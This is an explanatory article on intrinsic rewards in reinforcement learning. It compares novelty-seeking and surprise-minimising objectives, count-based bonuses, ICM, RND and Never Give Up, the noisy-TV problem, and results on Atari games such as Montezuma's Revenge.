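# Trade-offs between intrinsic motivation objectives in reinforcement learning agents

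## What is an intrinsic reward, and why can two of them pull in opposite directions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot's surroundings. A human designer usually writes the reward to fit a task, for example by giving the agent points when its game score goes up. This is called the task reward, or extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience instead. The software compares what has just appeared on the screen with what appeared before, and one rule rewards the agent when the two differ, while another rewards it when they match. Researchers have built agents using each rule, and the two kinds of agent can behave in opposite ways in the same game.

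### How a reinforcement learning agent works

At each step the environment is in some state, meaning everything about it that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state (sometimes partly by chance), and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, nowadays usually a neural network. Learning changes the policy to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over time. In their survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 received a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return.

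Games usually run in episodes. In Atari tests, an episode begins when the software resets the game and often ends when the player loses the last life. The score is the undiscounted sum of the rewards during the episode, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*.

Often the agent receives only an observation of the state. A single frame of a ball game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so many agents take the last few frames together as input. An environment that hides part of its state is called partially observable. One state can also produce many observations, a case that Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) analyse at length in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*. In a room with a television tuned to static, for example, the pixels differ at every step even when the agent stands still and nothing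 of consequence changes. An intrinsic reward computed from pixels will then differ greatly from one computed from the agent's position.

### A bonus, or the only reward

Task rewards can be very rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player earns points only for finding objects or reaching a room's exit, after a long run of exact moves. Agents that explore by pressing a random button now and then almost never get that far. In *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam and Sastry (2017) noted that the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which outplayed people at many Atari games, scored below a novice human at this one. An intrinsic reward gives such an agent something to learn from until it reaches a task reward.

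In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) calls a reward intrinsic if it is computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime. Such a reward can be added to the task reward as a bonus. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) write the sum that the agent maximises as r + αb, where r is the task reward, b is the bonus, and α is a weight that someone has to choose.

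Aubret and colleagues put a weight on each term and point out that either weight can be zero. When the weight on the task reward is zero, the agent learns from the intrinsic reward alone. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents this way in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the score only to evaluate them. They also removed the signal that an episode has ended, because it carries a good deal of information about the task. In *Breakout*, for example, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score.

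In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards and grouped them by what they measure. Curiosity rewards measure prediction error, uncertainty or progress in an internal model of the world. Entropy rewards measure how little the agent has sampled a region of states. Competency rewards measure how reliably the agent's choices lead to distinguishable outcomes. They include empowerment, which is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it then observes. An agent has high empowerment where it can reach many different futures and choose among them. Much of the work on curiosity and entropy rewards relies on a single quantity, surprise.

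### Surprise and entropy

A probability model assigns each possible state a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is, and the numbers add up to 1. The simplest model counts the agent's visits to each state and divides by the total number of steps. Suppose an agent has spent ten steps in a building, eight of them in the corridor, one in the kitchen and one in the cellar. This model gives the corridor a probability of 0.8 and the other two rooms 0.1 each. The surprise of a state s is −log p(s), the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

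| Room | Steps out of 10 | Surprise (bits) | Reward to a novelty seeker | Reward to a surprise minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 8 | 0.32 | +0.32 | −0.32 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 3.32 | +3.32 | −3.32 |
| Cellar | 1 | 3.32 | +3.32 | −3.32 |

Entropy is the average surprise, with each state weighted by how often it occurs. In this example it is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.92 bits. It would be 0 if the agent spent all ten steps in the corridor, and 3.32 bits if it spent one step in each of ten rooms. State entropy therefore measures how widely and evenly the agent's visits spread over the states.

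Average surprise equals state entropy only if the model is accurate. Otherwise it is higher, and the difference is the model's error. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built *SMiRL* (surprise minimising reinforcement learning) on this relation. If the agent moves into the cellar for good and nobody updates the model, state entropy falls to zero because the agent is always in the same place, but surprise is still 3.32 bits at every step, all of it due to the model's error.

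### The same number with the sign reversed

The agent now chooses its eleventh step. A novelty seeker's reward is the surprise itself, which is 3.32 for the cellar and 0.32 for the corridor. A surprise minimiser's reward is log p(s), the same number with a minus sign, so it receives −3.32 for the cellar and −0.32 for the corridor. The two agents need not differ in any other way. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) lists the two rewards one under the other.

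Each visit also changes the model, though, and the agent is maximising its total reward over time. If it goes to the cellar and stays for 30 steps, the cellar accounts for 31 steps out of 40 and its surprise drops to 0.37 bits. The novelty seeker now gets little reward there and does better to move on, while the surprise minimiser receives only a small penalty and can settle. A surprise minimiser can therefore learn to accept more surprise now in exchange for less later. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that builds a shelter against changeable weather.

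Hugessen and colleagues built two small worlds to show the contrast. In Maze, nothing moves except the agent, which has to find a goal. In Butterflies, the agent can catch butterflies that move about at random. The novelty seeker learned to reach the goal in the maze, but it caught no butterflies, since free butterflies keep producing new arrangements. The surprise minimiser caught the butterflies, which stopped the changes, but stood still in the maze. The researchers chose these worlds to bring out the difference, so the result does not show how often it arises elsewhere, but it does show that neither objective suits every environment. Novelty seeking produces purposeful behaviour in a static world, where the agent finds anything new only through its own effort. Surprise minimisation does so in an unstable world, where state entropy rises unless the agent acts to limit it. A novelty seeker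 is attracted to randomness that it can neither predict nor learn from (the noisy TV problem), while a surprise minimiser tends to stay where nothing happens (the dark room problem).

The two rewards are exact opposites only if they use the same probability model, and in practice they often don't. Burda and colleagues' agents predict the next observation from the current one and the action, whereas a SMiRL agent tracks how often states have occurred. If an agent walks a fixed circuit of ten rooms, each room has a surprise of 3.32 bits under the frequency model. A model that predicts the next room from the current one soon makes no errors, so its surprise falls to zero. The novelty seeker would therefore earn nothing from the circuit and the surprise minimiser would be penalised at every step, so both would do better to leave.

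### One episode or a whole lifetime

The building example did not specify which experience the agent uses to measure surprise or novelty. An agent can use only the current episode, clearing its record at each reset, or all experience since training began. The basic form of SMiRL refits its model within each episode, while most novelty bonuses for fixed environments use all experience since training began.

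Henaff and colleagues tested a lifetime bonus and an episodic bonus, both based on counts of the agent's position. The lifetime bonus was 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to that position so far, so it was 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. The episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit in each episode and 0 after that. In one test, the agent had to cross rooms with lava for walls, and reaching the exit earned a reward of about 1. On a single map, agents averaged 0.99 with the lifetime bonus and 0.83 with the episodic bonus. With five maps in rotation, the averages were 0.23 and 0.98, and with a new map each episode they were 0.00 and 0.87. The lifetime bonus failed on new maps because its counts carried over, so an agent that had often visited the top-left corner of old maps got little bonus for visiting that corner on a new one, even if the exit was there.

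The ranking reversed on a single fixed map of branching corridors, where the lifetime bonus scored 0.96 and the episodic bonus 0.10. An episodic bonus gives the same reward for any corridor, so an agent with time for only one per episode can keep returning to the same dead end. A lifetime bonus runs out there, which makes the next corridor more attractive. The results also depend on what the agent counts. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages ("You see here a key") instead of positions, agents with the lifetime bonus solved the lava rooms even with unlimited maps, because the messages mean the same thing on every map.

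### Uncertainty that learning can and cannot remove

Each toss of a fair coin gives an agent one bit of surprise, even after a million tosses. A light that blinks in a fixed but unfamiliar pattern may also start at about one bit, but the surprise falls to zero as the agent's model learns the pattern. The coin's uncertainty is irreducible, or aleatoric, while the light's is reducible, or epistemic. Average surprise is the sum of the outcome's true randomness and the model's error, so a reward for surprise rewards both.

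One remedy is to reward the agent for improving its model. Achiam and Sastry's version, learning progress, is the log-probability that the updated model gives to an outcome minus the log-probability that an older copy gave it. For a coin flip, the two copies soon give the same probability, so the reward vanishes. Information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, serves the same purpose. Achiam and Sastry's experiments supported such rewards less clearly than the theory does. On simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, plain surprise performed well throughout, while learning progress faltered on some. In one simple task, the model converged so early that the reward fell to zero before the agent had learned anything useful. They argued that an attraction to noise may do little harm if the agent finds the task reward first.

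Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1990 design gave an agent an intrinsic reward proportional to its world model's prediction errors, and the 1991 successor rewarded expected improvement instead, according to Schmidhuber (2010). The 1991 paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, explains the change by noting that in a partly random environment, an agent rewarded for errors will concentrate on the parts that nobody could predict. The new system had a second module that learned how reliable the world model's predictions were, and the agent earned a reward when that reliability changed, on top of any external reward. In a grid world of 100 states, some with random responses and some with regular ones, the world model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

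### Why the tests are games

Most experiments on these rewards use games. Machado and colleagues give three reasons for using Atari games: they vary enough to demand general competence, they challenge people, and someone other than the experimenter designed them. Games also run quickly. Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) report in *ViZDoom* that their research version of the shooter *Doom* ran at nearly 7,000 frames a second on one processor core, compared with 35 in normal play. Games also keep a score, which researchers can withhold from the agent during training and then use to measure its performance.

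The Atari suite offers about 60 Atari 2600 games, which agents generally play from the screen image. MinAtar (Young and Tian, 2019) shrinks five of them to a 10×10 grid to save computing time. VizDoom gives the agent a first-person view of a three-dimensional world. MiniGrid, which the Farama Foundation maintains, is a library of flat grid worlds with mazes, doors, keys and boxes. In *Tetris*, the player fits falling blocks into complete rows, which then disappear. Careless play fills the board, so the game serves as a standard unstable environment. Crafter is a small survival world in which the player gathers materials and makes tools to unlock achievements, such as crafting a stone pickaxe. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) rewrote Crafter to run up to 250 times faster, then extended it with elements of the dungeon game *NetHack*. *Minecraft* is a commercial game in which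 players mine and build in a world of blocks and are free to set their own goals.

Atari games tend to favor agents that seek novelty. The original console had no source of randomness, so the same sequence of actions always led to the same result, and a good enough model could learn to predict almost everything the agent encountered. Machado and colleagues recommended adding randomness through "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the player's last action instead of using the new one. Designers also build games to lead players from one new thing to the next, and Burda and colleagues suggested that this may be why curiosity so often raises the score.

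## What does an agent do when it is rewarded for novelty?

Rewarding novelty requires a measure of how new a screen is. Exact comparison fails in a video game because almost every screen differs from all earlier ones by at least a few pixels. The main methods solve this problem in different ways. Agents trained on such rewards have walked through mazes, dodged enemies and moved from room to room without receiving any points for it, and in many games their scores also rose.

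### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward is the count bonus from the previous section, 1/√N for the Nth visit to a state.

| Visit number N | 1/√N | 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A bonus of 1/√N shrinks at the same rate as the error in an agent's estimate of an action's average result after N tries, so it reflects how much the agent still has to learn. A bonus of 1/N fades much sooner, adding up to about 5.2 over the first hundred visits, compared with 18.6 for 1/√N. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus shrinking as fast as 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal learning. The square-root version also performed better in their own tests on 60 Atari games after 200 million frames.

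On Atari screens, however, N is nearly always zero. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen, and checked how much that probability rises after the model sees the screen once more. Call the probability ρ before and ρ′ after. If the model were simply counting, ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1), where N̂ is the pseudo-count of the screen and n̂ is the total. Solving the two equations gives

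N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

In the building from the previous section, the agent had spent one of its ten steps in the kitchen, so ρ is 0.1. Another step there would raise this to 2/11, or 0.182. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.818 / 0.082, which is 1, the true count. The formula also works for a screen the agent has never seen, if the model has been trained on similar ones. If the model gives the new screen a probability of 0.02, and 0.03 after training on it once, the pseudo-count is 1.94, as if the agent had already seen the screen about twice. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) covers a case with only four possible observations, where the pseudo-count is exactly one more than the number of earlier occurrences. The bonus for a new observation is then 1, as in the table.

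Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count in *Freeway*, where the player walks a chicken across a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. It stayed well below the true count, but it was still lower for rare events than for common ones.

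In *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 rooms, their DQN agent visited 15 rooms in 50 million frames with the bonus and two without it. With the bonus, its mean score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, at a time when most published agents averaged close to zero. The researchers had also changed how DQN estimates future reward, and without that change the agent still explored but soon lost its gains. When they gave the bonus to a different learning algorithm, A3C, the mean score after 200 million frames was only 142.5, or 1,127 if they stopped treating each lost life as the end of an episode.

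### Predicting the result of an action

Another way to measure novelty is to have a model predict what will happen next and reward the agent when the prediction is wrong. Predicting every pixel is a poor choice. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high even though the leaves make no difference to the agent.

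Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) tries to leave the leaves out. One network turns each screen s into a short list of numbers, its features φ(s). An inverse model takes the features of two consecutive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this guess shapes the features, and since the leaves are no help in guessing the action, the features have no reason to include them. A forward model then takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, written φ̂. The reward is the squared error of that prediction, times a constant:

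r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Pathak and colleagues first tried this in a nine-room VizDoom map where the only task reward was +1 for finding a vest. When the agent started at least 270 steps from the vest, A3C alone never learned to reach it, while A3C with ICM reached it every time. From 350 steps away, ICM succeeded in about two-thirds of runs, and a version that predicted pixels never did. ICM still found the vest from 270 steps away when white noise covered 40% of the screen.

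They then removed the task reward. In VizDoom the agent learned to follow corridors instead of getting stuck against walls, and it often crossed the whole map. In *Super Mario Bros.* it got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, though it received no reward for doing so. It stopped at a pit 38% of the way along, because jumping the pit takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Some of what it had learned carried over to the third level, where, without further training, it covered an average distance of 319, compared with 42 for an agent trained from scratch on that level.

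### Fifty-four environments without a score

Two games are a small sample, but Burda and colleagues used the same kind of reward throughout their large-scale study. They rewarded the agent with the squared prediction error, which equals surprise (up to a constant and a scale factor) if the model's predictive distribution is normal with a fixed variance.

They also varied the features. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere. With features from an inverse model, as in ICM, the agent scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the 48 Atari games. With features from a fixed network with random weights, the figure was 70%. The learned features beat the random ones in only 55% of the games, which the researchers took as a sign that these games are visually simpler than people had assumed. In one transfer test in *Super Mario Bros.*, where an agent moved from a daytime level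 to a night-time one with different colors, only the learned features helped.

Beating random play is a weak test, and the percentage of games in which the agents did so does not show by how much. Some of the behavior was more impressive. With 2,048 copies of *Super Mario Bros.* running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking. In two-player *Pong*, with both players trained on the same curiosity reward, the rallies grew so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned.

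### Why games reward novelty by accident

These agents often scored points because reaching new screens meant passing obstacles that the game rewards players for passing. In *Breakout*, breaking a brick earns points and changes the wall. As more bricks are broken, the remaining pattern becomes more unusual and harder for the agent's model to predict from. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, picking up a key earns points, and the key opens a door to rooms the agent has not seen.

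An agent rewarded for novelty can learn to stay alive even when it gets no reward for survival. Burda and colleagues' agents received no end-of-episode signal, so losing a game carried no penalty. They learned to avoid losing anyway, because it sent them back to the start of the game, where their models already predicted nearly everything and so they earned little reward there. A count bonus would have the same effect. After 10,000 games of *Breakout*, the full wall of bricks at the start would earn an agent 0.01, while a half-broken wall it had never seen would earn 1. Pathak and colleagues explain the *Mario* agent's skill with enemies similarly, since a player who dies early sees only a small part of the level.

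How well an agent rewarded for novelty scores depends on how the game is built. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues found that curious agents scored lower than random play in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. They suggest that the score in such games has little to do with what the agent finds new, or that the agent explores them inefficiently. In *Pong*, a long rally keeps producing new situations, but a player scores only when the rally ends.

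### Predicting a random network

ICM's forward model has to predict an event, and the event may depend partly on chance. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent's model a problem whose answer is always the same for the same screen. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network receives random weights at the start and never changes, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network trains on the screens the agent meets and tries to output the same numbers. The reward is its squared error:

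r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but the error in predicting them is useful because a network predicts well on inputs that resemble its training data and badly on others, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar screen. The researchers checked this by training the predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with varying numbers of another digit. The error on that other digit fell as the number of examples rose. In one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the reward jumped when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, got past an obstacle or picked up an object, and it jumped most when the agent first took a torch.

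How an agent treats "game over" affects how much it explores. If its future reward drops to zero there, it has reason to avoid a risky jump even when a new room lies on the other side. Burda and colleagues instead let the novelty reward continue across episodes, so the only penalty for losing was the time it took to get back through familiar rooms. With this change and no task reward, agents explored more of *Montezuma's Revenge*. One run found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700.

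With the game score added as a second reward, RND agents averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm averaged 2,497 without the novelty bonus, and the human average was 4,753. RND was the first method to beat that human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One run visited all 24 rooms and finished the level once, with a score of 17,500. RND agents found no positive reward in *Pitfall!*, a jungle game with long stretches between treasures, and in *Private Eye* they averaged 8,666, compared with 69,571 for a human.

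RND agents also rarely finished the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND handles local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that extend over a whole level. A later variant, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), samples the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent, but it does not solve the problem of long plans.

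### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) multiplied an episodic bonus by a lifetime bonus from RND, so that some reward remains after the lifetime bonus fades.

The episodic part uses a memory that starts each episode empty. At every step, the agent turns the screen into features learned with an inverse model, as in ICM, and stores them. It then finds the most similar memories and sums their similarities to the current features. A memory with identical features counts as 1, and one at the typical distance between neighbors counts as about 0.001. This sum serves as the visit count n, and the episodic reward is roughly 1/√n.

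The lifetime part is a multiplier α based on RND. It is 1 when the RND error is at its running average and rises by 1 for each standard deviation above that. The full reward is

r = r_episodic × min{max{α, 1}, 5}

Suppose the agent enters a place that it has effectively visited four times this episode, so the episodic reward is 0.5. If the place is still new by lifetime standards, with an RND error two standard deviations above average, α is 3 and the reward is 1.5. Thousands of episodes later, α has dropped to 1 or below and the reward is 0.5. Earlier episodes can't reduce it further, so the agent always has a reason to explore the whole game again. One network learned 32 policies with different weights on this reward, including one with zero weight that was trained only on the game score.

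Badia and colleagues tested their agent's exploration in mazes whose walls changed color at random at every step. The agent went down each branch as far as it could before turning back. An RND agent only learned to avoid the walls, because moving back and forth between two squares was enough to show it new colors.

On Atari, Never Give Up scored above human level in 51 of 57 games. It averaged 8,400 in *Pitfall!*, where no earlier agent had scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-made features, and it crossed 14 rooms there before reaching the first treasure. In *Private Eye* it averaged 100,000. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it averaged 10,400, but so did the same underlying agent with plain RND, which suggests that the episodic memory added little in that game. Single-policy versions show how much depends on the game:

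| Single-policy version | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic reward only | 3,000 | 15,200 |
| Episodic reward × lifetime multiplier | 8,700 | 9,400 |

The multiplier nearly tripled the score in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It may have lowered the score in *Pitfall!*, but scores there varied too much across the three runs to be sure. Badia and colleagues point out that many rooms in *Pitfall!* look alike, so a new room earns little lifetime novelty, and that the on-screen timer keeps producing useless novelty. Even with the score withheld, the agent averaged above human level across five games with frequent points, which supports the link between novelty and progress. Training took 35 billion frames per game, or about 18 years of play at normal speed.

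### Where *Montezuma's Revenge* stands now

Agents have been able to match average human play in this game since 2018, and recent work aims to get further with less experience. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards the agent for learning progress, meaning improvement in its model. Its agent scored points within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. A re-implementation of Never Give Up earned no points in 50 million steps, a very small fraction of the experience used to train the original.

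The biggest advance in score comes from a method that keeps RND's measure of novelty but no longer uses it as a reward. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, argue that training a policy to maximize a novelty bonus wastes effort because the bonus keeps changing as the agent explores. Their program runs copies of a game in parallel, 32 in some experiments, and makes a short burst of random moves in each. When the player in one copy dies, the program overwrites that copy with the highest-scoring survivor, breaking ties by highest RND error. Points are so rare in these games that RND error usually determines the choice. A policy learns from the best routes only after this exploration, practising the last stretch first and then starting from earlier and earlier points.

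This search found high-scoring routes in about a tenth of the game steps that standard intrinsic-reward agents need. The trained policies scored far higher in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Venture* than earlier methods that also used no special knowledge of the game. The search needs a simulator that it can return to any saved moment, which a physical robot does not have.

Wayfarer, the agent in Lintunen and Machado's *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), uses neither saved moments nor parallel copies. It learns which features of its situation change slowly as it moves around. These features tend to separate regions with few connections between them. Wayfarer then trains pairs of skills, one earning an intrinsic reward for raising such a feature and the other for lowering it, so a skill can carry the agent from one region to another. The main policy learns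 from the game's score and can choose a whole skill as if it were a single button press. Among agents that learn from a single stream of play, Wayfarer is the best on ten of the hardest Atari games, with its largest gains in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*.

### Rewarding unpredictable futures

Researchers have continued to develop novelty rewards for training policies outside Atari. ICM's reward is based on predicting one step ahead, and RND's is based only on the present screen. C-TeC, the method in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), rewards an agent for reaching states from which the more distant future is hard to predict.

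It trains two networks on recorded play. One encodes a state and action as φ(s, a), and the other encodes a later state from the same recording as ψ(s_f). Training pulls the two codes together when the later state really did follow and pushes them apart when it comes from somewhere else. The reward is the distance that remains between them:

r = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)‖

The distance is small when the start strongly implies what follows, as in a dead end, and larger when many different futures are possible. In the ideal case, the average reward has two terms, the entropy of the future states and a term that is higher when the agent has reached those states before. C-TeC therefore favors known places that are far off in time over unvisited ones. Its reward also doesn't fade to zero once the agent has covered the environment, whereas the rewards of ICM and RND tend to.

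Without any task reward, C-TeC agents visited more distinct positions than ICM or RND agents in two mazes, one with a four-legged robot and one with a humanoid. They also moved a cube to more places with a robot arm. The humanoid learned to escape its U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which no agent trained with the other methods did. In Craftax-Classic, the fast version of Crafter, C-TeC agents unlocked more achievements than agents using ICM, RND or a bonus based on episodic counts.

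C-TeC's lead was less consistent over a closer rival, Episodic Novelty through Temporal Distance (ETD), which rewards an agent for being many steps away from everything it has already seen in the episode. The two methods did about equally well with the four-legged robot, ETD did better with the arm, and C-TeC did better with the humanoid, though its results varied more between runs. C-TeC also did clearly better in Crafter, a survival game. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that looking forward helps there because some states, such as having the right tool, make many others reachable. They did not test C-TeC on Atari, and they list learning from screen images as future work.

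## Why do novelty seekers watch noise, run into danger or stop exploring?

A novelty reward helps an agent play well only when finding new things takes the same skills as playing the game. An agent can see something new at every step by watching static, or by falling off a cliff in a different way each time. Some agents stop exploring while much of the map is still unseen, because the reward near them has run out or because they can't get back to the places where it remains.

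### How much time a noisy screen takes up

Fickinger and colleagues explain the attraction of noise with an equation for entropy. They assume that no two states ever produce the same observation, so each observation identifies the state behind it. Then

H(o) = E[H(o|s)] + H(s)

H(o) is the entropy of everything the agent observes. The first term on the right is the average emission entropy, which measures how much a single state's appearance varies, averaged over the agent's visits. The second term is state entropy. An agent can therefore raise H(o) by spreading its visits over more states, or by staying in one state whose appearance keeps changing.

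Suppose a building has 64 states. In one of them, the agent faces a screen that shows one of 1,024 images at random, which is 10 bits of noise. Each of the other 63 states looks the same on every visit.

| How the agent spends its time | Average emission entropy (bits) | State entropy (bits) | Observation entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally in all 64 states | 0.16 | 6.00 | 6.16 |
| Always at the screen | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
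| 94.2% at the screen, the rest spread evenly | 9.42 | 0.67 | 10.09 |

Observation entropy is highest when every possible observation is equally likely. This building has 1,087 possible observations, 1,024 on the screen and 63 elsewhere. The entropy-maximizing agent therefore spends about 94% of its time at the screen and less than 0.1% in each of the other states. With 20 bits of noise, the screen's share would be above 99.99%. A reward for state entropy alone would favor the first row, but an agent that sees only pixels can't compute that reward directly.

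### A television in a maze

The calculation assumes that the agent can move freely and has already found the best policy. Burda and colleagues saw no such attraction to noise in their games, so they built a test for it. The agent started in the room of a nine-room 3D maze that was farthest from the goal, and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents never found the goal with the task reward alone, but they usually learned to reach it every time when they also received a curiosity reward.

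The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, both with features from an inverse model and with random features. In some runs, the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

Burda and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the world isn't random, because a weak model or a limited view can make predictable events look random to the agent. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible case, in which agents looked for objects in 3D rooms that contained no noise. In the easy version, with one room and three objects, RND agents did worse than agents acting at random, because their prediction errors stayed high throughout.

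RND gives each image a fixed prediction target, which helps only if images repeat. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a grid world in which some cells show freshly drawn random pixels. RND's predictor kept receiving images it had never trained on, so the agent failed in the same way as one rewarded for raw prediction error. In Fickinger and colleagues' rooms with flashing lights, RND agents never learned to press the switches that stopped the flashing. A later section covers their remedy, a contest between two policies.

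Noise does not always hurt task performance much. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an RND agent with a goal-conditioned agent, which learns to reach a specified goal. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the noisy television, yet its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent. It also visited 91% of the 371 states, compared with 36% for the goal-conditioned agent. Many of the states differed only in what the television showed, so high state coverage can be a sign of distraction.

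### Leaving the noise out of the features

In ICM, Pathak and colleagues used only features that help identify the agent's last action, which keeps the agent from seeking out noise it cannot influence.

The protection fails when the agent can trigger the noise, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains. If the television picture changes when the agent presses a button, a new picture is evidence that the agent pressed it. Training then favors features that include the picture, but no model can predict which picture comes next.

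The method has drawbacks even without noise. Burda and colleagues warn that the features may leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect, which could include an approaching enemy. The features also keep changing during training, which makes the reward less stable.

### Information gain and disagreement between models

Information gain deals with noise more directly, because it rewards an observation only for what the agent learns from it. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of its world, and the reward is the distance between that distribution after the observation and the one before it:

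IG = KL( p(w | D) ‖ p(w) )

Here w stands for the model's parameters, D for the new data, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose a closed box contains a light that is either always red or always green, with equal probability. The agent gets one bit of surprise and one bit of information gain from its first look, and neither from later looks. Tossing a coin that the agent knows is fair gives it no information gain.

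Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a deep network. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* notes that the usual approximations, Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images. Even exact information gain can mislead an agent, as a proof in a later section shows.

Ensemble disagreement is a substitute that requires less computation. The agent trains several models on the same experience from different random starting weights, and its reward is the variance of their predictions. Suppose three models predict the brightness of the next image. After enough training on static, all three predict the average, 0.5, so the variance is zero even though each prediction is usually wrong. For the view behind an unopened door, they might predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.107.

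The agent has to train all of these models, and it needs many samples of the noise before their predictions converge on its average, so early in training it is still rewarded for watching the noise. In a maze where Le and colleagues' agents could watch static at any time, agents rewarded for disagreement between models did no better than agents with no intrinsic reward.

Disagreement can also reward an agent repeatedly for the same gap in its knowledge. Plan2Explore, a method from 2020, uses a learned world model to imagine short sequences of steps, and adds up the disagreement at each step. If the models disagree about what lies around a corner, an imagined route can collect the full reward for that corner many times over. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct for this with conditional information gain, which subtracts whatever the earlier steps of the route already account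 for. For the second step of a route, the reward is

r₂ = log( K₂₂ + c − K₁₂² / (K₁₁ + c) )

K₁₁ and K₂₂ are the disagreements at the two steps, K₁₂ measures how alike they are, and c is an estimate of the noise. Suppose both disagreements are 4 and c is 1. If they are unrelated, K₁₂ is 0 and the reward for the second step is log 5, or 1.61. If they are identical, K₁₂ is 4 and the reward is log 1.8, or 0.59. The same rule applies to later steps, with a subtraction for all the steps before them.

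Joseph and colleagues tested CIG on 12 tasks, five of them with noise that depended on the agent's actions. On the three noisy MiniGrid tasks, agents using RND, ICM and three other rewards almost never succeeded. Only CIG and Plan2Explore agents kept succeeding, and CIG agents did so more often on every task. CIG agents also did better without noise, succeeding about ten times as often as Plan2Explore agents in a test with a chain of rooms.

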